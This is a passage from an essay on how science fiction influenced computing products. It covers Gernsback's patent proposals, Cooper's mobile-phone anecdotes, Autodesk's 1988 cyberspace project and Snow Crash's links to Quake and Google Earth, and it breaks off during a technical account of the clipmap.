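# How science fiction has guided product plans and strategy in computing companies, from cyberspace to AGI

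## What it takes to show that a story shaped a product

Engineers and founders often say that a particular book or film, usually science fiction, showed them what to build. Some companies have borrowed words from the genre. The software firm Autodesk began a "cyberspace" project in 1988, using the novelist William Gibson's word for a computer-generated space that people enter. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, after the metaverse, the shared online world in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. People now associate stories about thinking machines with the laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans.

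Many engineers clearly read science fiction, but it is harder to show that a story changed a company's roadmap, its plan of what to build, in what order and toward what goal. An engineer may love a novel and still build what customers or rivals would have forced the company to build anyway. The evidence is also usually an interview given years later, when the product has succeeded and a reporter asks where the idea came from.

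### Stories as patents

The boldest early version of the claim came from Hugo Gernsback (1884–1967), a Luxembourg-born inventor. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Gernsback, Hugo*, he emigrated to America in 1904 to market his inventions and went from selling radio parts to publishing magazines. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine to print only science fiction. The legal scholars Hrdy and Brean (2024) studied his editorials and unpublished papers for *The Patent Law Origins of Science Fiction* and found that he thought of stories as analogous to patents.

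The Gernsback hypothesis, as it is now called, holds that science fiction doesn't merely predict inventions but causes them, by moving readers to build what it describes. Gernsback thought a story could do the same job as a patent. A patent gives an inventor a limited period in which nobody else may make, use or sell the invention. In return, the inventor publishes enough detail for a person skilled in the field to make it, and other people learn from the description and build on it. In a 1926 editorial, Gernsback told of an inventor who patents a mousetrap and sells the patent to a manufacturer, who finds that with a few changes it makes an excellent burglar alarm. In this analogy, the writer of a story is the inventor, and the reader who later builds the device is the manufacturer. It did not matter to Gernsback that the writer had no idea how to make the device work. A professional, he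 wrote in 1928, "gets the stimulus from the story and promptly responds with the material invention."

Gernsback knew that a patentable invention has to work and that the inventions in stories mostly don't. So on 30 August 1952, at the World Science Fiction Convention in Chicago, he proposed changing the law. A board of technical examiners would grant an author a "Provisional Patent" on any idea that looked feasible and technically sound. The author would then have thirty years to show that the device could work, and could then apply for an ordinary patent, which at the time lasted seventeen years. He seems to have based the thirty years on two favourite cases, Jules Verne's submarine and his own description of radar, each of which he reckoned had taken about 27 years to become real. He also wanted patent examiners to read more science fiction, so that they could refuse patents on devices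 that a story had already described.

Hrdy and Brean think Gernsback's proposed Provisional Patent would have been a disaster. Suppose Isaac Asimov had taken one out in 1956 on a computer that answers any question. He could have waited until 1986 to activate it, and under today's twenty-year term his claim would have restricted the computer industry until 2006, even though he had not taught anyone how to build such a machine. They also suspect Gernsback had a personal motive. In 1951 he had remarked, apparently in jest, that from some points of view the radio and other industries owed him several hundred million dollars.

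Thomas Edison told Gernsback in a 1919 interview that ideas are easy, but that turning them into commercial products is long, tedious and expensive work. This objection matters more than the previous one when studying companies, because a roadmap consists mostly of that work.

The hypothesis still holds as a claim about motive, since a story can make someone want a device decades before anyone could patent it. Hrdy and Brean's best example is Simon Lake, an American submarine builder who read Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* at ten or eleven and in his autobiography called Verne "the director-general of my life". Lake's submarine dived and surfaced by filling and emptying water tanks, as Verne's *Nautilus* did, and Verne cabled his congratulations when Lake finished one. This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets. Verne plainly influenced Lake, but the world would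 almost certainly have had submarines without Verne, since Robert Fulton had tested one, also called the *Nautilus*, in 1800.

### Radar, a prediction that influenced nobody

The example Gernsback was proudest of is a much weaker case. His serial *Ralph 124C 41+* ran in his magazine *Modern Electrics* from April 1911 to March 1912. Its hero, a great inventor of the year 2660, uses a pulsed beam of waves to find the position and speed of a Martian's spacecraft. Armed forces adopted radar in the late 1930s, and admirers called Gernsback a prophet.

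Gernsback's 1911 serial did predict radar. But Hrdy and Brean report that Robert Watson-Watt, the British radio engineer whom many people credit with radar, did not know of the story until much later and was surprised to learn of it. Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who admired Gernsback, wrote to him in 1944 that probably none of the people working on such beams in the 1930s had ever read the serial. The idea was also older than the serial. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had obtained patents in 1905 and 1906 on a device that detected ships by the waves they reflected.

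A story can correctly describe a device before it exists and still have no effect on its development. This is common because writers and engineers draw on the same science. Gernsback, for example, was editing an electrical magazine when he wrote his serial, and he was extrapolating from what radio engineers already knew. Showing influence therefore requires evidence, beyond the dates, that someone with a say in the product knew the story before making the decision.

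### Martin Cooper and the mobile phone

The mobile phone's inventor has said that a story mattered, but his account has changed. In the familiar version, Martin Cooper, who led the team at the radio maker Motorola that built the first handheld cellular phone, saw Captain Kirk use his communicator on *Star Trek* and set out to make one. A 2005 television film, *How William Shatner Changed the World*, told it that way, and Cooper went along. Ten years later he called the tale exaggerated. "It's one of the mistakes I made," he says in Good Times' *Cell Phone Inventor Martin Cooper on How His Technology Changed the World*, an interview he gave at 92. He hadn't argued with the film-makers' premise: "This is show business! We don't worry about facts!"

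Cooper now credits Dick Tracy, the comic-strip detective, instead. Tracy's creator, Chester Gould, gave him a two-way wrist radio in 1946, according to the Library of Congress. Reporters have repeated the new origin story as readily as the old one. The public broadcaster WVIA (2023) said that a comic book character had sparked the idea, and The Star's *He pioneered the cellphone* (2025) opens with an atom-powered wrist radio that Cooper never forgot.

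The details of Cooper's Dick Tracy story are inconsistent. The atomic battery did not appear in the strip until eight years after the radio. Good Times describes Cooper reading about the wrist radio as a child in the 1930s, but by his own account he started college in 1946. In Inventors Digest's *Marty Cooper recalls his first portable cellphone call*, he says that Motorola's engineers longed to shrink their police radios to wrist size and managed it when Tracy got a wrist videophone. Gould drew that videophone in 1964, but Cooper elsewhere dates the handheld police radio to 1965 or 1966. The strip may still have had some influence, but these inconsistencies suggest that an anecdote retold for fifty years can support only a limited claim. Cooper himself gives the strip a small role. "There are more practical reasons why we made the first cell phone," he says on the podcast *Living in the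 Future*, and he mentions Dick Tracy only "if there was an inspiration from a fictional character".

Cooper set out those practical reasons at length in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin Cooper* (2008). In the mid-1960s, Chicago's police commissioner wanted officers out of their cars and among the public, and asked Motorola for a radio they could carry. Cooper noticed that airport staff walked around with their radios in their hands all day. Doctors at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York complained about Motorola's unreliable early pagers but refused to give them back for repair. Cooper concluded from customers like these that people wanted to be reachable wherever they were.

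Competition from AT&T pushed Motorola to build a handheld phone. Around 1966 AT&T, then the largest company in the world, revived a 1947 plan from its Bell Laboratories to divide a city into small radio cells and hand each call from one cell to the next as the caller moves. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allots radio frequencies in the United States, for a large block of spectrum, and said that only AT&T could do the job. AT&T had car phones in mind. Motorola feared for its whole radio business. When Cooper heard in November 1972 that the FCC would soon decide, he gave the industrial designers two weeks to draw a handheld phone, and the engineers had one working by March 1973. It had over a thousand parts and weighed two and a half pounds. On 3 April Cooper used it to call his counterpart at AT&T.

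The oral history is also a recollection, recorded 35 years after the events, but much of what Cooper describes there can be checked against regulators' files and other companies' papers, unlike a private memory of a comic strip. It also gives a fairly clear idea of what would have happened without any story. AT&T was going to build cellular telephony in any case. Motorola's contribution was to insist on the handset, and the needs of police officers and hospital doctors are enough to explain that. In Good Times, Cooper also says that Motorola would not have started on cellular at all if AT&T had not tried to monopolise it.

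*Star Trek* became part of this history partly through hindsight. The communicator's hinged cover resembles the flip phones that people carried decades later, not the handset that Cooper's team chose. Motorola's designers did offer Cooper folding and sliding models in December 1972, but the team preferred a plain one-piece handset because it was less likely to break. Cooper's own rebuttal on *Living in the Future*, that the series came long after the idea, is also weak, because *Star Trek* went on air in 1966 and the handset project began six years later. The dates would allow an influence, but the claim is weakened because its only witness has withdrawn his testimony.

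The story also spread because it made the programme and its star look good and gave the inventor something more interesting to say than an account of a dispute over radio spectrum. People repeat stories like this from one interview to the next because nobody involved has a reason to check them.

Another mistake is to count only the successes. Gernsback's admirers remember that he predicted radar but tend to leave out his concentration helmet, which was sealed so tightly that it needed an oxygen tube. They also tend to leave out his "hydraulic fishery", a giant pump for sucking fish out of the sea, which he patented but could not interest the fisheries in. H. G. Wells foresaw motor carriages and flying machines in 1901, but in the same work he expected submarines only to suffocate their crews. A list of gadgets that appeared in fiction and then in shops can't show how often fiction leads to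 products unless someone also counts the gadgets that never arrived and the products that no writer foresaw. Tallies of science fiction in patents and research papers partly address this problem.

### Records from the time

Most of these problems can be solved with a record from the time, such as a memo, email, budget, codename or paper that someone wrote while the product was being planned. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the engineers' association IEEE, checked one popular anecdote against archival records in IEEE-USA InSight. Michigan Public (2013) had told listeners, as others had, that Dick Tracy's creator, Chester Gould, took the wrist radio from the inventor Al Gross. Magoun found no trace in Gould's archives of a meeting with Gross, and traces the idea instead to publicity about Motorola's portable radios at the end of the Second World War. If Dick Tracy did inspire Motorola's Martin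 Cooper, then on Magoun's account the strip's idea had originally come from Motorola's own products.

Records from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) are an older example of good evidence. On 2 August 1922 its general manager, David Sarnoff, wrote to his research director proposing a radio that a person could carry, eventually in the form of a watch. He named it the Radiolette and asked when to expect the first sample. By 6 September an RCA engineer had listed eight technical problems, the worst being the size of the batteries, and RCA ended the work at a meeting a week later. The letter and the engineer's notes survive, and they establish who wanted the device, when, and what stopped it. They also show that RCA had plans for a wrist radio 24 years before Gould drew one.

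Records from the time are also incomplete. Engineers rarely write down what they read as teenagers, and a memo may leave out a film that everyone in the room had seen. The lack of a written mention is therefore weak evidence against an influence. A later recollection can still count as evidence, particularly when it goes against the speaker's interest, as Cooper's retraction did.

### Five roles and three questions

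"Inspired by" covers several different things that a story can supply to a company, and they need different evidence.

- A specification of what a product does. In 1947 the US National Bureau of Standards demonstrated a two-way wrist radio that, according to Magoun, Cledo Brunetti had begun work on because of Gould's strip.
- A shared name. Inventors at New York University used Stephenson's "Metaverse" in a patent they filed in 1997, to explain what their animated figures were for.
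- A long-term goal. Motorola's engineers, if Cooper remembers rightly, wanted to get a police radio down to the size of Tracy's watch.
- Recruits. Lake read Verne as a boy and made submarines his career.
- Persuasion of managers, investors and the public. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke maintained in 1956 that writers like himself had brought space flight decades nearer, partly by helping the public to see what it would mean; a film can do similar work with what the scholar David Kirby calls a diegetic prototype, a device that does not yet exist but works normally inside the plot.

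A borrowed name is the easiest of these influences to document but the weakest evidence, since a company can give a novelist's term to something it had already decided to build. A story that served as a specification would support Gernsback's view most directly, but few stories contain enough detail. Recruitment may matter a great deal without leaving a trace in any particular product. A story can also shape a product by persuading funders who have read it, even if the engineers have not.

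Three questions apply to every case, from Autodesk's in 1988 to those of the AGI labs. Is there a record from the time, or only later recollection? Which of the five roles did the story play? And what would the company or its competitors have built without it? The last question can't be tested directly, but there is usually some evidence from earlier projects with the same aim and from rivals who were building the same thing without a story to guide them, as AT&T was when Cooper called.

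## Cyberspace at Autodesk and other early projects, 1975 to 1993

### The worm at Xerox

The computer worm takes its name from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a man releases a self-copying "tapeworm" program into a network and nobody can kill it. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes real programs of this sort that Shoch and Hupp built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. The paper opens with a passage from the novel, so a reader could easily conclude that Brunner gave them the idea.

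The centre had over a hundred Alto personal computers on a local network, the Ethernet, and many were idle at night, running only a memory test. Shoch and Hupp's worm was a single computation spread over several Altos, with one "segment" on each. To grow, a segment checked whether the machine at the next network address was free. If it was, the segment made it restart over the network and load a copy of the worm. The segments exchanged status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. The researchers used worms to display a cartoon of the day on colleagues' screens, make wake-up calls by telephone, and test the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

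In their acknowledgments, Shoch and Hupp instead trace the idea to their measurements of Ethernet performance, for which they had to control many machines at once. When they first experimented with programs that moved between machines, their colleague S. Weyer pointed out that Brunner's novel was relevant. They also credit earlier engineers. In the early 1970s, before the novel came out, Bob Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved itself from one computer to another over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well.

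One incident did resemble Brunner's novel. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and returned to find that dozens of Altos had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm loaded onto it and crashed it again, and some of the machines were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp broadcast a special packet that shut down every worm. They had built in this emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. They may have been thinking of Brunner's unkillable worm, but they don't say so, and the name is the only thing they clearly took from the novel.

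### Habitat and *True Names*

Fiction had more to do with Habitat, an online world that Lucasfilm's games division began in 1985 for QuantumLink, a service for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. Players used a joystick to steer cartoon figures called Avatars through about 20,000 connected scenes, and typed what they wanted to say. The world had its own money, shops and newspaper. Its builders, Morningstar and Farmer (1990), wrote in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* that "computer hacker science fiction" had inspired Habitat, notably Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981). They added "a touch of cyberpunk" (fiction about hackers in a harsh, corporate future), citing Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). They also listed childhood make-believe, role-playing games and other influences "too thoroughly blended to pinpoint".

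In Vinge's novella *True Names*, people wearing electrodes on their foreheads enter "the Other Plane", where complicated software appears as familiar objects. In *Cyberspace*, an article for game designers, Farmer (1989) called the novella "mandatory reading" and *Neuromancer* only "recommended". The historian Janet Abbate writes in *True Risks?* that Vinge's novella inspired a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. She quotes Mark Pesce, an early developer of virtual reality, who wrote that Vinge had given "the geeks" not only a vision but "a road map, a project plan".

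Pesce's phrase doesn't fit Habitat very well. Vinge gave the builders a long-term goal, a place where people meet through a computer, but they worked out the engineering themselves. Their hardest problem was running a shared world over a 300-baud telephone connection, which carried roughly thirty characters a second. They solved it by sending short descriptions of what people and objects were doing and leaving each home computer to draw the scene. They didn't choose the Commodore 64, which came with the business deal.

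The evidence for this influence is fairly good, because the builders recorded it themselves within about five years of starting, though not in a planning document. But other people had been building shared worlds without Vinge's influence. When Farmer posted his article to an online discussion group, a reader named Peter da Silva replied that a text-based system called Public Caves predated Habitat by more than ten years. Farmer welcomed the news and said it helped to validate 14 years of research into multi-user environments. That would date the start of the research to 1975, six years before *True Names*.

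Morningstar and Farmer had doubts about the other kind of cyberspace then in fashion, in which one person wears a headset and glove. They found the "almost mystical euphoria" around the equipment excessive, and thought users would care more about the people they met than about the equipment. Farmer was by then working for a subsidiary of Autodesk, which was building such a system.

### Walker's proposal

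Autodesk's main product was AutoCAD, a personal-computer drafting program that engineers and architects used and that brought in about $100 million a year. John Walker, a founder of the company, had given up day-to-day management and was worried about its direction. On 23 August 1988, he told Al Green, who then ran Autodesk, that its software development had "an almost total lack of technological direction" (Walker, 1988, *Technological Leadership*). Walker complained that the company kept launching products and then abandoning them. It had also neglected three-dimensional drawing for years, which had let a competitor, Cadkey, establish itself.

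Nine days later, in a memo dated 1 September and titled *Through the Looking Glass*, Walker (1988) urged Autodesk to get ahead by inventing the next way of using computers. He began with a history of computers that sorted them into generations by how people operate them, rather than by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips, as engineers usually do. For each generation, he named the barrier between the user and what is going on inside the machine.

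| Generation | How people operate the computer | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| First | Plugboards and switches | Front panel |
| Second | Batches of punched cards | The counter where users hand in their cards |
| Third | Typed exchanges on a teletype | Terminal |
| Fourth | Menus | Menu hierarchy |
| Fifth | Windows and graphical controls | Screen |

Walker thought designers had misled themselves by treating computer use as a conversation. "You are exploring another world," he wrote, so he believed designers should make that world easier to enter. He saw the screen as the last barrier, and the next step was to take the user through it.

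He defined a cyberspace system as one that gives the user "the illusion he is inside a world rather than observing an image". At a minimum, it had to show three-dimensional objects in stereo, sense the user's head position, and redraw the scene quickly as the head moved. It also had to let the user handle the objects. Sound, force feedback and smells could come later.

Walker wanted to build the first system from parts that anyone could buy:

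- The user would wear a helmet with a small video screen for each eye, which Autodesk could salvage from pocket televisions or camcorder viewfinders.
- A tracker on the helmet would report the head's position to an eighth of an inch and its angle to a quarter of a degree.
- A control computer would send each new viewpoint to two Amiga home computers, and each Amiga would draw an AutoCAD model as one eye would see it.
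- A glove from VPL Research, a small California company, would recognise hand gestures, and a second tracker on the glove would let the user point at objects and grasp them.

Speed mattered more than detail, because a picture that lags behind the viewer's head movements spoils the illusion and makes people dizzy. NASA had found that wireframe outlines worked better than shaded images that arrived late.

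These parts would cost less than $15,000, not counting the control computer, and Walker thought $25,000 was plenty to build the prototype. Three or four programmers could demonstrate something within two to three months, and products would follow within twelve months. He called the plan an "Autodesk Cyberpunk Initiative".

His reasons for spending the money were commercial. Autodesk's customers already designed three-dimensional objects on flat screens, so they would be among the first to want a better way. AutoCAD could make the models without modification. A good demonstration would also persuade hardware makers to develop better headsets. If Autodesk introduced the new interface first, people would associate it with the company as strongly as they associated windows and menus with Apple.

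### What Walker credited to fiction

Walker, who proposed the project, wrote his memo before the work began and named the fiction he had in mind. Martin Cooper's stories about the mobile phone lack this kind of record. Walker wrote that science fiction had extensively explored the idea of entering a computer. He mentioned Frederik Pohl's Heechee novels, the cyberpunk writers William Gibson and Rudy Rucker, and "even" the film *Tron* (1982), in which a programmer is trapped inside a computer.

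Walker's strongest claim is that Pohl's *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon*, the second Heechee book, inspired a product called Autodesk, and that the idea for that product played a significant part in the formation of the company. He was recalling events from about six years earlier, but he was writing to colleagues, some of whom had been there and could have corrected him. This is the memo's only claim that a particular book led to a particular product, and the product was unrelated to headsets.

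Walker seems to have worried that the fiction would count against his proposal, because right after listing it he warned readers not to conclude that the idea was infeasible or belonged to the distant future. As proof, he cited the computer graphics pioneer Ivan Sutherland, who built a helmet with two small cathode-ray tubes in 1968. Linkages joined the helmet to the ceiling and measured the wearer's head movements. People called it the Sword of Damocles because of the hardware hanging over the wearer. Walker thought its only serious flaw was that computers would not be fast enough for it for another twenty years.

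He also credited NASA's Ames Research Center in California with the first modern cyberspace system. The attachments he circulated with the memo were all nonfiction: a *Scientific American* survey of new interfaces, the NASA group's paper, an *Aviation Week* report on a helmet display that Navy aviators were testing, and a local newspaper article. In an introduction some years later, Walker said he had been interested in three-dimensional interfaces since he first heard of Sutherland's work in the late 1960s, more than a decade before any of the stories he named appeared.

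The hardware also came from engineers, partly by chance. The writer John Perry Barlow, who visited Autodesk in 1989, told the hardware's history in EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*. In 1985 Mike McGreevy of NASA noticed that the screens in a Radio Shack pocket television were small enough to fit two in a headset. VPL's glove began with Tom Zimmerman, who had always wanted to hear the notes when he played air guitar.

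Fiction supplied the name "cyberspace" but not the specification. Walker thought that "virtual reality" was an oxymoron and that "cyberspace" misused a root meaning control, but he adopted the latter "to avoid burdening the discourse with still another term".

Fiction also made the memo more persuasive. Walker quoted Gibson's line "The street finds its own uses for things" to suggest that customers would find uses that nobody at Autodesk had planned. He borrowed the memo's title from Lewis Carroll, along with the idea of a mushroom that works as a zoom command. He ended by saying that the computer industry had repeatedly realized dreams that people had dismissed as "only science fiction". These references probably made the proposal more exciting to programmers who read the same books, but his commercial case would have been just as strong without them.

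### Four years to a product

Autodesk launched the project soon after Walker circulated the memo. The programmer Eric Gullichsen had a prototype working within 90 days, according to Walker's note on his website, Fourmilab. By Christmas 1988 the project had a staff of eight.

Barlow put on the headset and found himself in a small office floating in space, with a glowing golden hand in front of him. He could fly by pointing and pick up a book by making a fist inside it. By then the team had replaced Walker's salvaged televisions with VPL's headset. According to Farmer, the headset was priced at $9,400 and the glove at $8,800, together more than Walker had budgeted for all the parts.

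In 1989 the team showed the system at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, where visitors pedalled a stationary bicycle that took off in the virtual world if they went fast enough. On 2 November Autodesk showed a more practical use at Autofact, a manufacturing trade show in Detroit. Bobak (1989), a visitor who described the event in an online newsgroup, watched a demonstration in which the user could copy a knob from a model of a car radio, enlarge it to 26 times its size and go inside to look at its structure. The system sent any changes back to AutoCAD. Bobak also used the system to tour a virtual house and saw the bottom of its swimming pool.

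He also copied out the information sheet, dated 24 October 1989, that Autodesk was handing to visitors. In it, the company promised a product within a year. Autodesk told its customers that the project grew out of text terminals and Xerox's desktop interface, and did not mention any novelists.

By mid-November, about two weeks after the Detroit show, only one full-time programmer was left. William and Meredith Bricken had gone to a research programme at the University of Washington, and Gullichsen and Pat Gelband had left to start a virtual reality company, Sense8. Barlow blamed the technology's vast but vague promise. It seemed to have endless uses, but none was close to earning a return, and people who thought it was important disagreed about what it was for.

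Autodesk shipped its Cyberspace Developer Kit, a set of C++ software libraries, in February 1993, more than four years after Walker had promised products within twelve months. In its press release, Autodesk (1993) priced the kit at $2,495 and said that programs made with it would run on an ordinary PC, with or without a headset. Ricki Frankel, the kit's product manager, pointed out that people wouldn't always want to wear a glove and helmet: "what if they need to answer the telephone or send an e-mail?" Autodesk also said that it had first demonstrated the system at Autofact in November 1988. That date is probably a year too early, since the project began only after the September memo and the prototype took up to 90 days.

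The kit was supposed to define the next generation of computing, but its launch seems to have drawn little notice and few sales. In March, Weberg (1993) answered a newsgroup post by Andrew Hudson, who was surprised by the lack of interest and said that only eight Autodesk resellers carried the kit. In August, Bjorn (1993), a member of the California Institute of Technology who was just starting to learn C++, offered his copy for resale in *FOR-SALE* a few days after getting it, because it looked too complicated for quick work. Autodesk did not give up at once, and Tech Monitor reported a second release that worked with Windows.

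Walker thought Autodesk had managed to "squander a once-in-a-decade opportunity". He blamed a gap between research and marketing, and a general paralysis in the company, and said the chance to "own the market" had gone long before 1993. He had an interest in blaming the management rather than the idea, but his account is supported by a memo he wrote in August 1988, before the project existed, in which he was already complaining that Autodesk neglected its new products. He also assumed that there was a market to own, which is much less certain. Barlow saw the lack of a profitable use in 1989, when the project still had its full staff, and the poor response to the kit suggests that the problem remained.

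### *Neuromancer* and the word "cyberspace"

Barlow also wrote in his article that Gullichsen had registered "cyberspace" as an Autodesk trademark, and that an irritated Gibson had responded by applying to register "Eric Gullichsen". Barlow knew the team and was writing within months of the events, so there was probably some sort of filing. But he gives no date and doesn't say whether the trademark office had approved it. Gibson's response may have been a joke.

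Autodesk's staff did not treat the word "cyberspace" as company property. Randal Walser, the programmer who stayed, wrote about the project around 1990. In *The Emerging Technology of Cyberspace*, he used the word as a common noun, which a company hoping to own it would not usually allow. He wrote that people with expensive simulators had already created many cyberspaces.

Walser also took the word "deck" from *Neuromancer*, where it means the device that characters use to enter cyberspace. He used it for Autodesk's whole apparatus, a personal computer with sensors, displays and props such as bicycles. Gibson's deck was small enough for a drawer and stimulated the nervous system directly, and Walser acknowledged that it was beyond the technology of the time. He wrote that the essential elements of Autodesk's deck had been available since the 1960s.

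Others at the time also thought Gibson's contribution was small. Da Silva wrote in his exchange with Farmer that Gibson had given the real technology little more than a name. *Situating Cyberspace* (Hayward, 1993), a study of how virtual reality became popular, concluded that Gibson had neither started the technology nor influenced its early uses. Gibson did not know about the work of Sutherland or NASA when he wrote his first novels.

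Hayward thought Gibson's real influence was on demand. His books made people want cyberspace before anyone could sell it, and journalists mentioned him in nearly every long article on the subject. This was free publicity for firms such as VPL and Autodesk, but it also led the public to compare the real products with an imagined version. A $2,495 programming library was bound to disappoint readers of *Neuromancer*. Gibson complained that corporate technicians took "all the cute technology" from his bleak novels and missed the irony.

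Other organisations would almost certainly have built headset systems without Gibson, because several already had. NASA wanted them for controlling robots at a distance, and the US Air Force wanted them for its pilots. At the University of North Carolina, future users of a new computer science building had walked through the design using a headset and a treadmill, and found a wall in the wrong place while it was still cheap to move. Walker had the same use in mind for AutoCAD's customers, but the university had developed it independently of Autodesk. Without Walker, Autodesk might not have tried it in 1988, but his interest dated back to Sutherland's work.

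Autodesk also left out a central feature of Gibson's cyberspace, which *Neuromancer* describes as "experienced daily by billions of legitimate operators". Autodesk's early system held one person at a time, and when Walser wrote, the company had only just begun work on letting people meet inside it. Club Caribe, Habitat's successor on QuantumLink, was closer to Gibson's idea in this respect, though it ran on the Commodore 64 with no headset or glove. By 1990 it had some 15,000 participants.

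## Neal Stephenson's novels and the products linked to them, 1992 to 2011

Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) describes the crowded, shared cyberspace that Autodesk had barely begun to build. Its hero, a hacker named Hiro Protagonist, wears goggles, and his computer draws a slightly different picture for each eye 72 times a second. He sees the Street, a boulevard 65,536 kilometres long that circles a black globe, where developers buy frontage and put up buildings. This virtual world is called the Metaverse. According to Metavert's *Snow Crash*, a standards body called the Global Multimedia Protocol Group, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, maintains it. People appear as avatars, animated bodies that can look like anything their equipment can draw. Anyone using a cheap public terminal appears in grainy black and white.

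Lucasfilm's game Habitat already had avatars. *Snow Crash*, a set of posts on the game designer Raph Koster's website, reproduces Randy Farmer's explanation of the word. Farmer explained that players had to telephone the service, so they reached into the game "quite literally through a silver strand", and the avatar was the player's incarnation in that world, just as a deity's avatar is its incarnation in ours.

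The novel also features a program called Earth, and the blog Ogle Earth (2005) collected the relevant passages. Hiro sees a detailed globe the size of a grapefruit hanging at arm's length. The Central Intelligence Corporation, a private company that trades in information, uses the program to look up all the spatial data it owns, including maps, weather data, architectural plans and satellite surveillance. Lower Manhattan appears in three dimensions, but Hiro gets only flat satellite images for less stable parts of the world.

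*The Diamond Age* (1995) is about a teaching device, *A Young Lady's Illustrated Primer*. It looks like a book, but its pages change in response to the child holding it. An aristocrat, Finkle-McGraw, commissions it to produce independent thinkers. Hackworth, the engineer who builds it, secretly makes a copy for his daughter Fiona, but robbers steal it and it ends up with Nell, a poor four-year-old.

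In *Exorcising us of the Primer*, the software designer Andy Matuschak (2024) explains how the Primer teaches. The Primer tells Nell a long fairy tale in which she is the princess, and hides lessons in the plot. She works out how the chains in a castle encode letters, and over weeks progresses to Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of computing theory. When she plants carrots, a page turns into a microscope that shows her the cells on a root. The Primer also adjusts how much it helps. Nell tries to light a fire with wet logs and fails until she is in tears, and then a spark lands in some dry grass. When she keeps failing, a gust of wind blows dry leaves towards her. Matuschak points out that the Primer arranges both events as hints, without telling her so. Over several years, it reads aloud to her, then helps her sound out words, then lets her read alone. A human actress, Miranda,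 performs its voice.

### *Quake*

Michael Abrash, a graphics programmer at Microsoft, read *Snow Crash* in 1993 or 1994. He then joined id Software, a small games company in Texas, where he and John Carmack wrote the graphics technology for the shooting game *Quake* (1996). In *Michael Abrash's GDC 2013 Presentation* (Abrash, 2013), he told game developers that he had instantly realized that a lot of the Metaverse was already feasible, and that joining id was the best way he could see to help build it.

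His second account, *Introducing Michael Abrash, Oculus Chief Scientist*, which he wrote on joining the headset company in 2014, gives a more complicated story, in which the novel made him receptive but Carmack's talk persuaded him. He had already turned Carmack down once because he was busy with Windows NT. When Carmack invited him to dinner at a Thai restaurant in late 1994 or early 1995, Abrash knew he would get another offer and that he would refuse it. Carmack then talked for two hours about how he was going to build cyberspace, and after that Abrash found it hard to imagine doing anything else.

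Abrash gave both accounts almost twenty years later, when he was working on virtual reality and had reason to present his career as a path towards it. But he is describing his own motives, and the second account makes his decision look more accidental than the first does. The accounts are reasonably good evidence that the novel helped to recruit him.

There is much less reason to think the novel shaped the game. *Doom*, id's previous hit, stored its maps on a flat plane, so a level could not have one room above another. Carmack wanted the next game to have a true three-dimensional engine, in which objects could move and turn in any direction. The level designer Sandy Petersen recalls in Shacknews' *The Making of Quake, Part 1* that this "was the focus". In *Mike Abrash on how is it to work at Valve*, Abrash also lists multiplayer games over the internet, scripting, and mods, which are players'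 own modifications of the game. Those features brought *Quake* closer to a Metaverse, but id had technical reasons for all of them, and another company's game, *Descent*, offered full three-dimensional movement in 1995. Abrash concluded that *Quake* "wasn't the Metaverse", because it was still only images on a screen.

### Google Earth

In 2001 a young company called Keyhole released EarthViewer, which let people zoom down from space to a picture of their own neighbourhood. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned the program into Google Earth. The people who made it disagree about where the idea came from, and in April 2006 the blogger behind Ogle Earth (2006) compared three of their accounts. John Hanke, who ran Keyhole, credited *Snow Crash*. Michael Jones, Google Earth's chief technology officer, credited the tricorder, a handheld scanner in *Star Trek*. Mark Aubin credited *Powers of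 Ten*, a flip book by the designers Charles and Ray Eames. By July the blogger had reported a fourth account in *First we take Manhattan* (2006), from Keyhole's co-founder Avi Bar-Zeev, who gave some of the credit to Al Gore. As US vice president, Gore had called for a "Digital Earth" in 1998.

Records from Keyhole's early years support two of these versions. Boing Boing's *EarthViewer* (2002) described the program as a software version of Stephenson's Earth, and its writer had just had lunch with Bar-Zeev. When Google bought Keyhole, Google vice president Jonathan Rosenberg (2004), in *Power of 2*, compared the software to the Eameses' 1977 film *Powers of Ten*, which travels from inside an atom to the edge of space. People were making both comparisons within a few years of the launch, but neither text shows what the engineers had in mind when they started.

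Jones gave a fuller history in Geospatial World's *First Person*, and it doesn't mention *Snow Crash*. He was working at Silicon Graphics (SGI), which made graphics computers, when he came across another company's program for zooming in on satellite images. Negotiators had used it to draw the border at the Bosnian peace talks. Jones combined the idea with a new graphics method, the clipmap, in a demonstration that SGI showed at conferences around the world. Aubin describes the demonstration in a passage reproduced on the Spanish site Menéame. The view moved toward Europe, dropped to the Matterhorn and reached a Nintendo 64 games console, then passed through its case to a chip with SGI's logo before returning to space.

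The clipmap lets a computer display a picture too big for its memory. An older method, the mipmap, stores a picture as a stack of copies, each half as wide and half as high as the one before, so that the computer can draw distant surfaces from a small copy. For a picture of the whole earth, the sharpest copies are enormous. The clipmap keeps only a square window from each of the large copies, centred on the place the viewer is looking at, and loads new strips at the edges as the viewer moves. With a window 2,048 pixels wide, each sharper copy adds only about four million pixels to memory, even though the full copy is four times the size of the next smaller one. *The Clipmap* (Tanner, Migdal and Jones, 1998) describes an application that displayed a 170-gigabyte picture this way at 60 frames a second. In his technical explanation of Google Earth, reposted by the blogger qiuye, Bar-Zeev refers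 readers to this paper.

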